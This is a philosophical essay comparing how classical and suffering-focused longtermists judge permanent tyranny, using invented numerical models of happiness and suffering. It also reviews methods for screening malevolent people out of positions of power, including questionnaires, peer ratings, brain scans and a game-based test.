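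A tyrant could also cause any of the three catastrophes Bostrom describes that may leave survivors. He could do so by banning research, by using advanced technology only to glorify himself, or by seizing power once civilisation is advanced and ruining its good prospects.

Few classical longtermists dispute that the future could be enormous. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, put the number of galaxies humanity could ever affect at 20 billion. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. The other two premises are more controversial.

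### How narrow is the target?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even if humanity avoided extinction, ended poverty and let people live more or less as they liked, the future would probably still fall well short of how good it could be.

The "best feasible future" is the one humanity would get if things went better than in 99.99 per cent of the possibilities. A "mostly-great" future is at least half as good as that. A future is exactly half as good if getting it for certain is worth the same as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

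Their test case is "common-sense utopia", a society in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Yet this society might be making a huge mistake that none of its members would complain about. It might be far too small, or it might treat digital minds as property and leave them much worse off than they could have been. It might also ban the best things in life. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist, who thinks only conscious experience matters to well-being, could arguably see as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

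Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only 0.5^5, or about 0.03. One future in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. If we take 0.48 as the best feasible value, only about 1.5 per cent of futures are mostly great. A tyrant who held one factor down at 0.05 would keep the future's value below 0.05, however well he did on the other four.

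*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake to let the factors run only from zero to one, because we could easily produce futures of negative value. This omission is serious in a model of tyranny, since multiplying a utopia's value by a small positive number can reduce it to almost nothing but can't make it negative. It's also unclear why the factors should multiply. A classical utilitarian would multiply the number of lives by their average happiness, but wouldn't necessarily also multiply by diversity.

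A better argument for a narrow target starts from the classical utilitarian's own assumptions. If total value is proportional to resources, a mostly-great future has to use most of the available resources, and use them well. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than typical ones, much as a few books outsell nearly all the others. In one survey they mention, over half of respondents said their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet, but the conclusion requires only that few uses of a star system produce more than half as much happiness as the best use. Most ways of filling the universe would then fall short of a mostly-great future.

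People who think value has an upper limit can worry less about losing a flourishing future. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on an unbounded view and 0.8 on two bounded views. They find most bounded views implausible or just as demanding, often because a tiny proportion of suffering would spoil an otherwise excellent future. But someone who accepted the 0.8 figure would have much less to fear from a ruler who kept humanity happy in one solar system.

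A narrow target also weakens the argument in one respect, because a free society would probably miss it too. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill said in *What We Owe the Future* that he expected surviving civilisation to achieve less than 1 per cent of the value it could. He later revised this to between 5 and 10 per cent. So a tyrant would be responsible for only part of the gap between his regime and the best feasible future. If a free world would achieve 7 per cent on average and a tyranny 1 per cent, we would lose six of the seven percentage points we could have expected.

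### Why mistakes need correcting

Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that it often wasn't obvious, even to the victims, that these practices were wrong. If a Babylonian king could have made his society's values permanent, he would probably have kept slavery without thinking of it as a moral choice. MacAskill calls this danger value lock-in, and it's why he worries about lasting control even by well-meaning people.

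Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could use AI to preserve a constitution, and suggests a partial answer to the problem of interpreting a founder's orders centuries later. The regime would store the original AI and reload it to check whether later versions still followed the same goals, as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what their constitution meant. Someone would still have to explain the new situation to the reloaded AI.

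A regime could also make sure that nobody wanted a correction. Most future minds will probably be artificial, so their designers could choose what those minds want, and biological parents might eventually be able to make the same choice for their children. A dictator whose subjects were certain never to rebel would not need to spy on them. Forethought concludes that a permanent global dictatorship need not be totalitarian. Such a regime would fall outside the definition of stable totalitarianism used here, but the classical argument would still fully apply to it.

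The weak point is the assumption that free societies correct their mistakes, which Forethought gives several reasons to doubt. The spread of liberal values might be an accident of which countries industrialised first and won the major wars. Many victims of past injustice won their rights through protests and strikes, but farmed chickens can't protest or strike. People who will never exist can't object to their non-existence either, though on a classical view their absence may be the greatest loss.

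Freedom doesn't guarantee that values will improve. They could get worse, and a ruler who locked in good values would prevent this. The premise is more defensible as a claim about odds. Nobody today knows which values are good enough to keep for a billion years, so a society that can still revise its values is more likely to end up with good ones than a society that has to choose correctly the first time.

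### Fanatics who forbid other people's happiness

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds a reason to expect an especially large loss under fanatical rule. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that fanatics may have "fussy" and intolerant preferences, regarding almost every possible arrangement of matter as immoral, even those full of flourishing.

On Moorhouse and MacAskill's account, classical utilitarianism is a fussy view, because few futures come close to the best by its standard. But fussiness alone doesn't cause the loss, since a classical utilitarian would still much prefer a galaxy of moderately happy Buddhists to an empty one. A fanatic who considers false worship an abomination would prefer the empty galaxy. He therefore has a reason to stop other people from settling space even if he has no plans to settle it himself, and the result could be billions of lifeless galaxies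 in which nobody suffers.

Intolerance also makes compromise difficult. An environmentalist and a religious believer could divide the stars so that both got most of what they wanted, with nature reserves in one region and temples in another. A fanatic would refuse this deal because heretics would still exist in the other region.

The loss would be smaller if the fanatics wanted to have large families and spread across the universe. A trillion devout, contented people would enjoy a great deal of happiness, even if a utilitarian thought their beliefs were false. The size of the loss would depend on what the ideology permitted, and Althaus and his co-authors say only that the waste is possible.

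*Endgame Philosophy* similarly criticizes Bostrom for failing to treat genocide as a threat to the whole species. People who commit genocide want to eliminate some ways of being human for good, which fits his own definition of a permanent constraint on humanity's potential. A classical utilitarian could agree only if losing those ways of life also reduced well-being in the long run, beyond the suffering and death of the victims.

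### The selfish ruler

A dictator might want palaces, admirers, a very long life and a galaxy to himself, but not care what happens elsewhere and let other people settle the remaining 20 billion galaxies as they please. The classical argument fails in this case. His own galaxy may be a terrible waste, but his poor values affect only a tiny part of the future and everyone else can go on correcting mistakes, so nearly all of the future's potential value survives.

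He probably wouldn't be so relaxed, because free settlers with billions of galaxies might one day be strong enough to overthrow him. If he planned to live forever, he would have a reason to ban settlement, or to supervise it so closely that nobody else was really free. Caution alone could then lead a selfish ruler to cause as much waste as a fanatic.

His desires might not have a limit either. Forethought points out that a selfish person could consistently want two thousand blissful copies of himself twice as much as one thousand, or want to collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or to build more and more shrines to himself. A classical utilitarian would at least count the copies in his favour, because they would be happy.

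### The kindly ruler who permits no change

A ruler might sincerely want his subjects to be happy. Suppose he cures their diseases, ends poverty and abolishes war. Then, fearing that somebody will spoil what he has achieved, he forbids any change to the law or to what schools teach. People can marry, travel, paint and play football, but they can't campaign to change anything he considers settled.

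A kindly ruler might be right about almost everything and still lose most of the future's value. If he permanently settled the status of digital minds while he thought they were mere software, his successors would still treat them that way when there were trillions of them. 80,000 Hours describes a kind of "digital totalitarianism", in which a state exploits such minds and denies them rights. The ruler could create such a state by accident. Or he might decide that a hundred billion people were enough. Nobody alive would be worse off, so no one would have much reason to object.

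It sounds odd to call the kindly ruler's world a dystopia. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a contributor warns that measuring everything as a fraction of the best feasible future can make good futures sound barren or hollow. Our own world with all the pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, yet most of us would be delighted to live in it. Ord's phrase "little or no value" fits the kindly ruler's world only when compared with what humanity could have had, because its value measured from zero could be very large.

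Classical longtermists' objection to this ruler also depends on the alternative. They would prefer him to a century of wars followed by a sadist's rule. But if the likely alternative were a free and fairly peaceful world with a 10 per cent chance of settling the galaxies well, they would consider his caution a disaster, even though no one would suffer from it.

### Prosperity without political freedom

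The kindly ruler's subjects have also lost their political liberty, which the argument so far has counted only as a cause of later mistakes. A classical utilitarian can count this loss only for its effects, because H − S has no term for freedom. A ban on elections is bad if it leads to fear, frustration, bad policy or a worse ruler later on, and otherwise it makes no difference to the total.

In practice these effects are large. People usually know more about their own lives than an official does, a free press reports disasters that ministers would rather hide, and voters can remove a government that ignores them. Advanced AI might weaken some of these effects. A regime that could measure how each of its subjects felt would no longer need complaints to find out who was unhappy, though it would still need a motive to help them.

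A tyranny that did care about its subjects might design them to be blissful and to have no wish to vote. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a future full of "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Hedonists might think this future was close to the best possible. People who hold an objective-list view, on which things like knowledge, friendship and perhaps autonomy are good for us in themselves, might think it had lost almost everything of value.

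On such a view, how much value is lost under the regime depends on how the goods combine. Say a society scores 0.9 for happiness and 0.1 for autonomy. Averaging the two gives 0.5, so happiness makes up for much of the missing autonomy. Multiplying them gives 0.09. Most people who value freedom would probably want something in between, since they'd rather be happy and unfree than miserable and unfree, but wouldn't accept any amount of happiness as a replacement for running their own lives.

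*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends political liberty as both an end and a means, which gives two separate grounds for objecting to the prosperous dictatorship. However, someone who values autonomy for its own sake may have to tolerate some suffering that people freely choose or cause, whereas a classical utilitarian would prevent it if doing so increased total welfare.

### Could a satisfied dictator let others flourish?

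The case of the selfish ruler raises a more general objection, because even he could use only so much of a galaxy's resources for himself. Forethought notes that selfish wants usually become less pressing as people get richer, while the wish to do good may not. If so, a ruler with even a slight wish to do good would eventually spend most of his resources on it.

To see how this works, suppose a dictator has R units of resources, spends x on himself and gives the rest to a good cause. His satisfaction is

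ln x + a(R − x),

where a measures how much he cares about the cause. He does best when x = 1/a. If a is one in a million, he spends a million units on himself, no matter how rich he is. With a trillion units, he would give away 99.9999 per cent.

The result depends on his selfish satisfaction being logarithmic. If it rose linearly, with a slope greater than a, he would keep everything. Forethought puts the total wealth of today's billionaires at around $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at 5 per cent, and their giving at around $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. They may be saving to give later, and none of them is anywhere near as rich as a ruler of galaxies would be, but their giving doesn't fit the pattern the objection predicts.

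The dictator would also have to give to the right cause. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable and pursuing it. AI advisers wiser than any philosopher could help him, but he would have to want their honest advice, and politicians mostly choose advisers who already share their outlook. He might ask how best to serve his religion or nation without questioning whether he should.

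With many people in power, it matters less if most of them are wrong. Suppose one person in a thousand would come to hold the best moral view and act on it. A single ruler chosen at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of being such a person. Among a hundred power-holders, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent, and among ten thousand it's almost certain. That person could then trade for whatever the others value least, such as distant galaxies. Under a dictator, nobody can make this trade, because he can take anything his subjects own.

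Dividing power can also lead people with the same values to give more to moral causes, an idea from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*. Suppose a million people have one unit of resources each, and each values a unit spent on a shared moral cause a thousandth as much as a unit spent on herself. Acting alone, each keeps her unit. If they all agree to contribute, each gives up something worth 1 to her and gets something worth 1,000. A dictator with the same values and all million units would spend everything on himself, since each unit is worth 1 to him that way and 0.001 if spent on the cause. An agreement to contribute does need a way to stop people from cheating.

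MacAskill has given three reasons for expecting a global dictator to do worse than a world of shared power: he would probably have worse values, public debate would disappear, and he would have no one to trade with. A commenter on *How to make the future better* disputes all three, arguing that seizing power with AI might reward technical foresight more than ruthlessness. AI-powered persuasion could also wreck public debate in a free society, and a wise dictator could set up something better. He might trade with distant civilisations he could never contact, if each side could predict what the other would do. These replies show that a dictator could turn out well but give little reason to expect it, especially as he would have to become wise after winning a contest that may select for other qualities.

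Dividing power also leaves rivals who can threaten one another, so the case for it assumes that people can find a way to prevent the worst threats.

A classical longtermist who believes the target is narrow may also be tempted to seek absolute power herself. If hardly anyone else will ever share her values, she might think the future will be good only if she controls it. Forethought rejects this reasoning with a rough calculation. Somebody with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold might raise the value of the future, by her own standards, by one part in a million. If instead many people would converge on good values under decent conditions, the future is already worth far more. With a 10 per cent chance of capturing that value if humanity survives, she could do as much good by reducing the risk of extinction by one part in a hundred thousand. The calculation wouldn't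 deter someone who was already close to absolute power and sure that she was the exception.

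## How far the two judgements coincide

Classical and suffering-focused longtermists may both judge permanent tyranny to be one of the worst possible outcomes, but for different reasons. The classical longtermist condemns it mostly because it would prevent happiness, and the suffering-focused longtermist mostly because it would cause suffering. They may also disagree about how much effort should go into preventing it rather than into something else.

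### Six futures

The model compares six futures, each with made-up values for happiness (H) and suffering (S). In the free future, people settle the galaxies and keep their liberty, and a little suffering remains. In a variant of it, a cruel regime permanently holds 1 per cent of all resources, so H and S are each 99 per cent of the free future's value plus 1 per cent of the cruel global dictatorship's. In the comfortable autocracy, a kind ruler permits no change. In painless stagnation, a tiny, mildly contented society never grows.

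The table gives three scores for each future. H − S is the classical score, H − 50S is the score for someone with a k of 50, and −S is the score on the strict view, which is pure negative utilitarianism.

| Future (invented numbers) | H | S | H − S | H − 50S | −S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free future | 1,000 | 10 | 990 (1st) | 500 (1st) | −10 (4th) |
| Free future, cruel regime holds 1% | 990.1 | 14.9 | 975.2 (2nd) | 245.1 (2nd) | −14.9 (5th) |
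| Comfortable permanent autocracy | 100 | 1 | 99 (3rd) | 50 (3rd) | −1 (3rd) |
| Painless stagnation | 5 | 0 | 5 (4th) | 5 (4th) | 0 (joint 1st) |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 (5th) | 0 (5th) | 0 (joint 1st) |
| Cruel global dictatorship | 10 | 500 | −490 (6th) | −24,990 (6th) | −500 (6th) |

It makes sense to compare scores only within a column, because a unit means something different in each.

The cruel global dictatorship comes last in every column. Even on the classical score, it is 490 units worse than extinction. A classical utilitarian therefore shouldn't be indifferent between the two, but someone who applied Bostrom's maxipok rule literally would be, because both are existential catastrophes.

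The first two rankings are identical, so somebody can give suffering fifty times the weight of happiness and still rank the futures in the same order. On these numbers, the order stays the same until k reaches about 64. At a k of 100, the free future, the comfortable autocracy and extinction all score zero, because the first two contain a hundred units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Above 100, the free future falls below the comfortable autocracy, and both fall below extinction.

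On the strict view, the comfortable autocracy is also better than the free future, because it contains one unit of suffering instead of ten. It contains less because it is a tenth of the size, and a free society that stayed equally small and contained as little suffering would be just as good.

Baumann proposes setting extinction aside, which in the model means deleting the extinction row. Much disagreement would remain, because a strict negative utilitarian would still choose stagnation over freedom and a classical utilitarian would still strongly object. But few suffering-focused longtermists are that strict, so his claim that almost all longtermists share a lot of ground may well be true of the people he has in mind.

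The table has no column for people who think that no happiness can make up for the worst agony, because S adds headaches and torture together. If the free future's ten units are all mild and the cruel regime's are mostly torture, these people would put the free future first, as a classical utilitarian does. But they might put the variant with the 1 per cent regime below extinction, since the happiness of the other 99 per cent couldn't compensate for the torture.

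### How cruel does the dictatorship have to be?

The figure of 500 for the dictatorship's suffering (S) is the one most worth varying, since nobody knows what an unchecked tyrant would do. The dictatorship ranks last on the classical score if its subjects suffer more than they enjoy life, and last on the strict view if it contains more suffering than the free future. Both thresholds happen to be an S of 10 here. With a k of 50, any S above 0.2 is enough. Both views would therefore still rank the dictatorship last if the true figure were almost fifty times lower.

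When S is below 10, the two camps no longer agree. A drab, frightened police state that seldom tortures anyone might have an S of 8. Its classical score would be 2, which is far below 990 but slightly better than extinction. A strict negative utilitarian would prefer this police state to the free future, and would now rank the free future last. The two camps therefore agree about cruel permanent regimes but can disagree completely about those that are merely oppressive.

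The amount of suffering in the free future also matters. Suppose free companies found it profitable to run trillions of digital minds in pain, and S rose to 600. The classical score would fall to 400, still far above the alternatives. The suffering-focused score, with a k of 50, would be −29,000, below the cruel dictatorship's score. The shared verdict therefore depends on free societies avoiding incidental suffering on that scale, and people who worry about factory farming have some reason to doubt that they will.

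### A regime that holds part of the world

If a cruel regime holds a share s of all resources and everyone else stays free, the model gives

H = 1,000 − 990s and S = 10 + 490s.

If tyranny makes up 1 per cent of the future, the classical score falls by about 1.5 per cent, from 990 to 975.2, while suffering rises by 49 per cent, from 10 to 14.9. For someone who weights suffering 50 times as heavily as happiness (k = 50), the loss is just over half of the free future's value.

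| Cruel regime's share (invented numbers) | H − S | H − 50S | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 500 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 982.6 | 372.6 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 975.2 | 245.1 | 14.9 |
| 2% | 960.4 | −9.8 | 19.8 |
| 6% | 901.2 | −1,029.4 | 39.4 |
| 25% | 620 | −5,872.5 | 132.5 |
| Everything | −490 | −24,990 | 500 |

For someone with a k of 50, a regime with just under 2 per cent of the resources is enough to make the whole future worse than extinction. On the classical score it would need about 67 per cent.

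Althaus has made the same point. He thinks a totalitarian or fanatical regime is considerably more likely to control a non-trivial fraction of the future than all or most of it, and puts the chance of such partial control at perhaps more than 1 per cent. He adds that this is much more important from an s-risk-focused perspective than from an "upside-focused" one, which is concerned mainly with achieving a very good future.

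This seems right, but the classical loss is larger than "1.5 per cent" suggests. On the classical score, a loss of 14.8 units is as bad as raising the risk of extinction by one and a half percentage points, and classical longtermists work hard to prevent much smaller increases. With a k of 50, the same regime is as bad as raising that risk by 51 percentage points, so the difference between the camps is still very large.

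The present distribution of power suggests roughly which rows of the table are relevant. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as the three authoritarian states clearly under fanatical rule, and puts their combined share of world GDP at about 0.5 per cent. Liberal democracies have roughly 75 per cent. Althaus has suggested, as a naive extrapolation, that a coalition of autocracies might end up with 20 to 25 per cent of the future. But many autocracies are closer to the comfortable kind than the cruel kind. If comfortable autocracies held a quarter of the resources, happiness and suffering would both fall by 22.5 per cent, which a classical utilitarian would regret and a strict negative utilitarian would welcome.

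Shares could also come from a deliberate division. MacAskill once suggested splitting the universe equally among ten billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He now seems more pessimistic about such proposals, according to Althaus and his co-authors. They estimate that 500 million to a billion people, or 6 to 12 per cent of humanity, could be classed as ideological fanatics. If all of them used their galaxies as the cruel regime would, the classical score would fall by 9 to 18 per cent, and there would be four to seven times as much suffering as in the free future. That is surely too pessimistic. The estimate relies mostly on old surveys about support for violence and depends heavily on the threshold for fanaticism. Someone who tells a pollster that killing civilians is sometimes justified may not want to cause suffering as the cruel regime would.

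Because the model adds things up, only the probability of a regime multiplied by its share of the future matters. A regime that is certain to hold 1 per cent of the future is exactly as bad as a 1 per cent chance of one that holds everything. A 1 per cent chance of a regime with a 1 per cent share is one-thirtieth as bad as a 0.3 per cent chance of a global one, on all three scores. Partial tyranny deserves more attention than global tyranny only if it is much more likely or if its share would be substantial.

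In January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74 per cent chance that the arrival of transformative AI would be multipolar, with several powers rather than one dominant power, up from close to 50 per cent in 2024. This is some reason to think a single world regime is less likely, but a world with several powers needn't include a cruel one.

The classical score would be much more sensitive to small shares if torture were more intense than joy. In the model, the cruel regime can produce at most 500 units of suffering from resources that would give free people 1,000 units of happiness. If it could produce about 98,000, a regime with 1 per cent of the resources would cancel out the happiness of the other 99 per cent, even for a classical utilitarian. Nobody knows whether minds could suffer that much more intensely than they could enjoy themselves, so a classical longtermist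 who is unconcerned about a small, distant tyranny is in effect assuming that they couldn't.

### Same verdict, different reasons

The model also separates each camp's reasons for objecting to the dictatorship. Moving one percentage point of probability from the cruel dictatorship to the free future raises the classical score by 14.8. Of this, 9.9 comes from extra happiness and 4.9 from avoided suffering, so two-thirds of the classical objection is to lost happiness. With a k of 50, the gain is 254.9, and 96 per cent of it comes from avoided suffering. On the strict view, the gain is 4.9, all from avoided suffering.

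This difference affects what each camp would accept in place of the dictatorship:

| One percentage point of probability moves (invented numbers) | H − S | H − 50S | −S |
|---|---|---|---|
| From cruel dictatorship to free future | +14.8 | +254.9 | +4.9 |
| From cruel dictatorship to comfortable autocracy | +5.9 | +250.4 | +5.0 |
| From cruel dictatorship to extinction | +4.9 | +249.9 | +5.0 |
| From extinction to free future | +9.9 | +5.0 | −0.1 |

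If the cruel ruler died and a mild one inherited the regime, which remained permanent, both a classical utilitarian and someone with a k of 50 would welcome the change. The classical utilitarian would think it achieved only 40 per cent of what full liberation would have achieved, while the person with a k of 50 would put the figure at 98 per cent.

They would also worry about different tyrants. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that the very worst outcomes matter most, perhaps especially from an s-risk perspective, because a few cases probably cause most of the harm. Suppose the model has ten possible dictators. Nine would cause 50 units of suffering each and the tenth, a determined sadist, would cause 4,550, so the average is still 500. Compared with ten free futures, the sadist accounts for 93 per cent of the extra suffering but only 37 per cent of the classical loss. A classical utilitarian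 would still have reason enough to fear the other nine, because each would also deprive the future of nearly all its happiness.

The two camps would judge an ambitious conqueror differently if he took no pleasure in other people's pain. He might turn the world into a comfortable autocracy or leave most of it empty, and a classical longtermist would consider either outcome a catastrophe. A suffering-focused longtermist would have less to fear from him, unless his wars or carelessness caused suffering.

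One can go further and argue that writers on malevolence overstate the overlap, because a malevolent person with advanced technology seems more likely to kill everyone, or to wreck civilisation, than to build an enormous torture state. Killing everyone takes one success. An astronomical amount of deliberate suffering requires the tyrant to win, keep control for a very long time and want the suffering enough to go on paying for it. Let q be the chance that a malevolent ruler creates the cruel dictatorship, and assume that otherwise he causes extinction. Moving a percentage point of probability from such rulers to the free future is then worth

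9.9 + 4.9q on the classical score, and 5q − 0.1 on the strict one.

The classical gain hardly depends on q and lies between 9.9 and 14.8 whatever the ruler does. The strict gain is negative when q is below 2 per cent, zero at 2 per cent, and 0.4 at 10 per cent, which is less than a tenth of the simple model's figure. So this objection does not change the shared verdict on the cruel dictatorship, but it weakens the case that stopping malevolent people in general is equally attractive to everyone. With a k of 50, the gain is still positive at any q, and at 10 per cent it is about six times the gain from moving the same amount of probability from extinction.

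### How much effort each camp would give it

People who agree on the verdict can still disagree about how to spend money. On the classical score, cutting the probability of the cruel dictatorship by one percentage point is worth about one and a half times as much as cutting the probability of extinction by the same amount. A classical longtermist's money is therefore better spent on work against tyranny if it shifts at least two-thirds as much probability as the same money would shift through work against extinction. Someone with a k of 50 would choose work against tyranny even if it shifted only a fiftieth as much.

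The size of each risk limits how much anyone can reduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that over the next century the risk of a permanent cruel dictatorship is 0.3 per cent and the risk of extinction is 3 per cent. On the classical score, eliminating the tyranny risk would be worth 4.4 units and eliminating the extinction risk 29.7. A classical longtermist should therefore value a 15 per cent cut in the extinction risk about as much as eliminating the tyranny risk. For someone with a k of 50, eliminating the tyranny risk would be worth about 76 units and eliminating the extinction risk only 15. These two people have opposite priorities even though they rank all six futures in the same order.

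Few classical longtermists have said exactly where permanent tyranny ranks among their concerns. According to the wiki entry *risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours, which stresses existential risk, rates malevolent actors a "potential highest priority area", which the entry explains as an issue that could rank as a top global challenge if people examined it more thoroughly. This rating encourages further investigation but falls some way short of ranking the problem alongside the risks already at the top of the list.

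MacAskill went further in one respect when he argued, in a 2020 remark quoted in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, that the rise of fascism and Stalinism was a bigger deal in the twentieth century than the invention of nuclear weapons. He explained that an ideology that couldn't last forever by its own strength can still become permanent if it survives until some event locks in whatever values are then dominant. But he was judging the importance of past events, and his reason was persistence rather than cruelty, so a gentle but mistaken ideology would worry him in the same way.

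Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives classical longtermists a more general reason to look beyond extinction. It assumes strong longtermism and argues that many interventions still rival reducing existential risk in expected value. Whether they do depends on how likely people are to converge on good moral views, how good the best futures would be, and how likely events in our lifetimes are to have very persistent effects. If even a free world would probably waste most of its potential, improving the futures in which humanity survives is worth more relative to preventing extinction. Preventing tyranny is one way to improve them, but it must be weighed against many others, such as improving moral reflection in democracies.

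On the suffering-focused side, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* reports a hypothesis that the most likely foreseeable causes of s-risks are agents with highly advanced technology who are willing to cause massive suffering in pursuit of their goals. This ranks such agents much higher than anything comparable from the classical side does. However, the category includes agents who cause the suffering unintentionally. It would include a company that runs suffering software to save money, and a free society that allows the company to do so. Even suffering-focused longtermists who give high priority to dangerous agents in general therefore do not necessarily give high priority to tyrants.

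Althaus and Baumann describe work on malevolence as valuable "from many moral perspectives" and as a promising focus area for longtermists. The verdict shared by all three scores is enough to support the first claim. The second also depends on how likely malevolent rule is, how much anyone can do about it and what else the money could fund, so a classical longtermist could accept the first claim and reject the second.

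Concern about fanatics may also change the two camps' plans to different degrees. Most measures that Althaus and his co-authors recommend overlap with what longtermists already do, so a classical longtermist might only reorder existing priorities. They think the change could be greater from an s-risk perspective, where some kinds of work that had seemed neutral or even counterproductive may look promising.

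## Keeping malevolent people from lasting power

In 2020, Althaus and Baumann mostly proposed ways to screen candidates for power and keep out the cruel ones. Newer work on AI-enabled coups aims to limit what anyone in power can do, whatever their character. Reliable tests of character would be very useful, but nobody yet has one that a clever liar couldn't beat.

### Measuring the right trait

Existing scales of dark traits don't always pick out the people who would be most dangerous in power, so Althaus and Baumann want better ones. They give the example of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. Eight of its 20 items cover coldness, including manipulation and a lack of guilt, and most of the rest cover impulsive or criminal behaviour. Each item is worth up to two points, and the usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30 out of 40. A callous but patient and law-abiding minister with full marks for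 coldness and none for anything else would score 16, well below the cut-off.

A new scale could leave out impulsiveness and measure coldness and sadism separately. This is probably the least controversial of the proposals, but however well designed the scale is, it won't work if people lie when they fill it in.

### Why questionnaires fail against clever liars

Suppose a questionnaire used to choose the head of a government AI project asks applicants whether they enjoy hurting people. Any applicant can see which answer is safer. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2026) explains that lying on such questionnaires changes how candidates rank, as well as making everyone look nicer. Say an honest applicant has a true callousness score of 2.5 out of 5 and reports 2.5, while a ruthless one has a true score of 4.5 and reports 1.5. The questionnaire then ranks the ruthless applicant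 as the kinder of the two.

People can cheat on self-report surveys, and those who cheat when a job depends on the answers are plausibly more worrying than those who don't. *What is malevolence?* therefore calls these surveys "pretty useless" for finding the most malevolent people when the stakes are high. Interviews have the same problem, and some people with strong dark traits report having fooled even their therapists.

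Some wrong answers on a questionnaire are sincere. The cult leader Amy Carlson usually believed she was a deity called Mother God, though at least twice she broke down and admitted she was an ordinary human. If a questionnaire had asked whether she cared about humanity, she might have sincerely said yes.

Statisticians can try to correct for faking, and *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* develops a model for this that uses how long people take to answer. But many harmless applicants also exaggerate their virtues, so faking isn't evidence that someone is cruel.

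### Associates, background checks and brain scans

A candidate can prepare his own answers much more easily than those of fifty people who have worked for him. Althaus and Baumann suggest asking peers and former colleagues to rate him, as some companies do with "360-degree" assessments. The choice of raters matters a great deal, since psychopaths in companies tend to impress their superiors but get bad reviews from subordinates. Still, a candidate may charm, bribe or frighten even his subordinates. Anonymity would protect raters from reprisals but also make it easier for a rival to slander the candidate. Althaus and Baumann think such ratings are valuable but unlikely to solve the problem completely.

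Background checks rely on what people have done. For a top-secret security clearance, investigators interview former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, review medical and psychiatric records and sometimes use a polygraph. Few people would put up with this for a routine job, but they accept it when the stakes are high enough. Thirty years of decent behaviour is hard to fake, but a malevolent person with good self-control may have behaved decently because he had no safe opportunity to do anything else. In elections, opponents already search candidates' pasts, and a candidate's supporters often refuse to believe what the opponents find.

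Physiological measures might be harder to manipulate. A brain scan might show that someone feels pleasure, or no distress, when he sees another person in pain. But to train such a test, researchers need people whose traits they already know. *Neural fingerprint of the dark triad*, a 2025 study, looked for links between dark traits and resting brain activity. It measured those traits with a 27-item questionnaire, and its participants' average scores were in the normal range. A test trained on such data would predict what ordinary people say about themselves. Training it on diagnosed psychopaths would create a different bias, because the most dangerous people are seldom diagnosed.

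Althaus and Baumann add that many neuroscience studies are too small to give reliable results and that MRI machines cost between $300,000 and $3 million. They also see an ethical problem in judging people by their brains rather than by what they have done.

### A test inside a computer game

In 2024, *What is malevolence?* reported that no existing measure of malevolence was manipulation-proof. Navas, Fernández-del-Río and Ramos-Villagrasa (2026), in *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality*, tried to address this by hiding a test in a science-fiction story. The player takes a job on a space base with a security problem and makes decisions as the plot unfolds. Some of these decisions are test items, each with three options that represent a low, medium or high level of dark personality.

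The researchers wrote 15 items, kept 12 after consulting four outside experts, and gave the game to 395 workers in Spain. They then dropped seven items that either contributed nothing to the overall score or didn't match the results of an ordinary questionnaire on the dark tetrad. Scores on the remaining five items correlated with the questionnaire at 0.40 for sadism, 0.35 for Machiavellianism, 0.23 for narcissism and 0.19 for psychopathy. These scores accounted for 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in how much workplace misconduct people admitted to. Once the researchers controlled for the five standard personality traits, the game no longer predicted misconduct.

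These results are modest and may still be overstated, because the researchers chose the best items and tested them on the same people. They also judged the game against a questionnaire, which is an odd standard for a test meant to catch people who lie on questionnaires. Nobody's job depended on the outcome, so the study doesn't show how the game performs when people have a reason to cheat.

Workers who played the game before filling in the questionnaire got slightly higher dark scores in the game than those who played it afterward. Navas and colleagues think this hints that games may be harder to fake, though they want more research. It could also mean the opposite, because the questionnaire may have shown people what the researchers were looking for and led them to choose more carefully in the game. Candidates for high office would know the game's purpose from the start and could do the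 same.

### Screening a thousand candidates

Suppose somebody develops a much better test. There are 1,000 candidates for powerful jobs, and 50 of them have highly elevated dark traits. The test catches 80 per cent of the 50 and clears 90 per cent of the other 950. The number of people it flags is

50 × 0.8 + 950 × 0.1 = 40 + 95 = 135.

Only 40 of the 135 people flagged, or 30 per cent, have the traits, so it would be badly wrong to announce that all 135 are dangerous. The test also misses 10 people who have the traits. But the 865 people it clears are a much safer group than the original thousand, because only 1.2 per cent of them have the traits, compared with 5 per cent before the test.

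How much a flag means depends on how common the traits are among the candidates:

| Share of 1,000 candidates with the traits | True cases flagged | Others flagged | True cases missed | Chance that a flagged person is a true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 103 | 87 | 26 | 54% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% |
| 3% | 24 | 97 | 6 | 20% |
| 1.2% | 10 | 99 | 2 | 9% |

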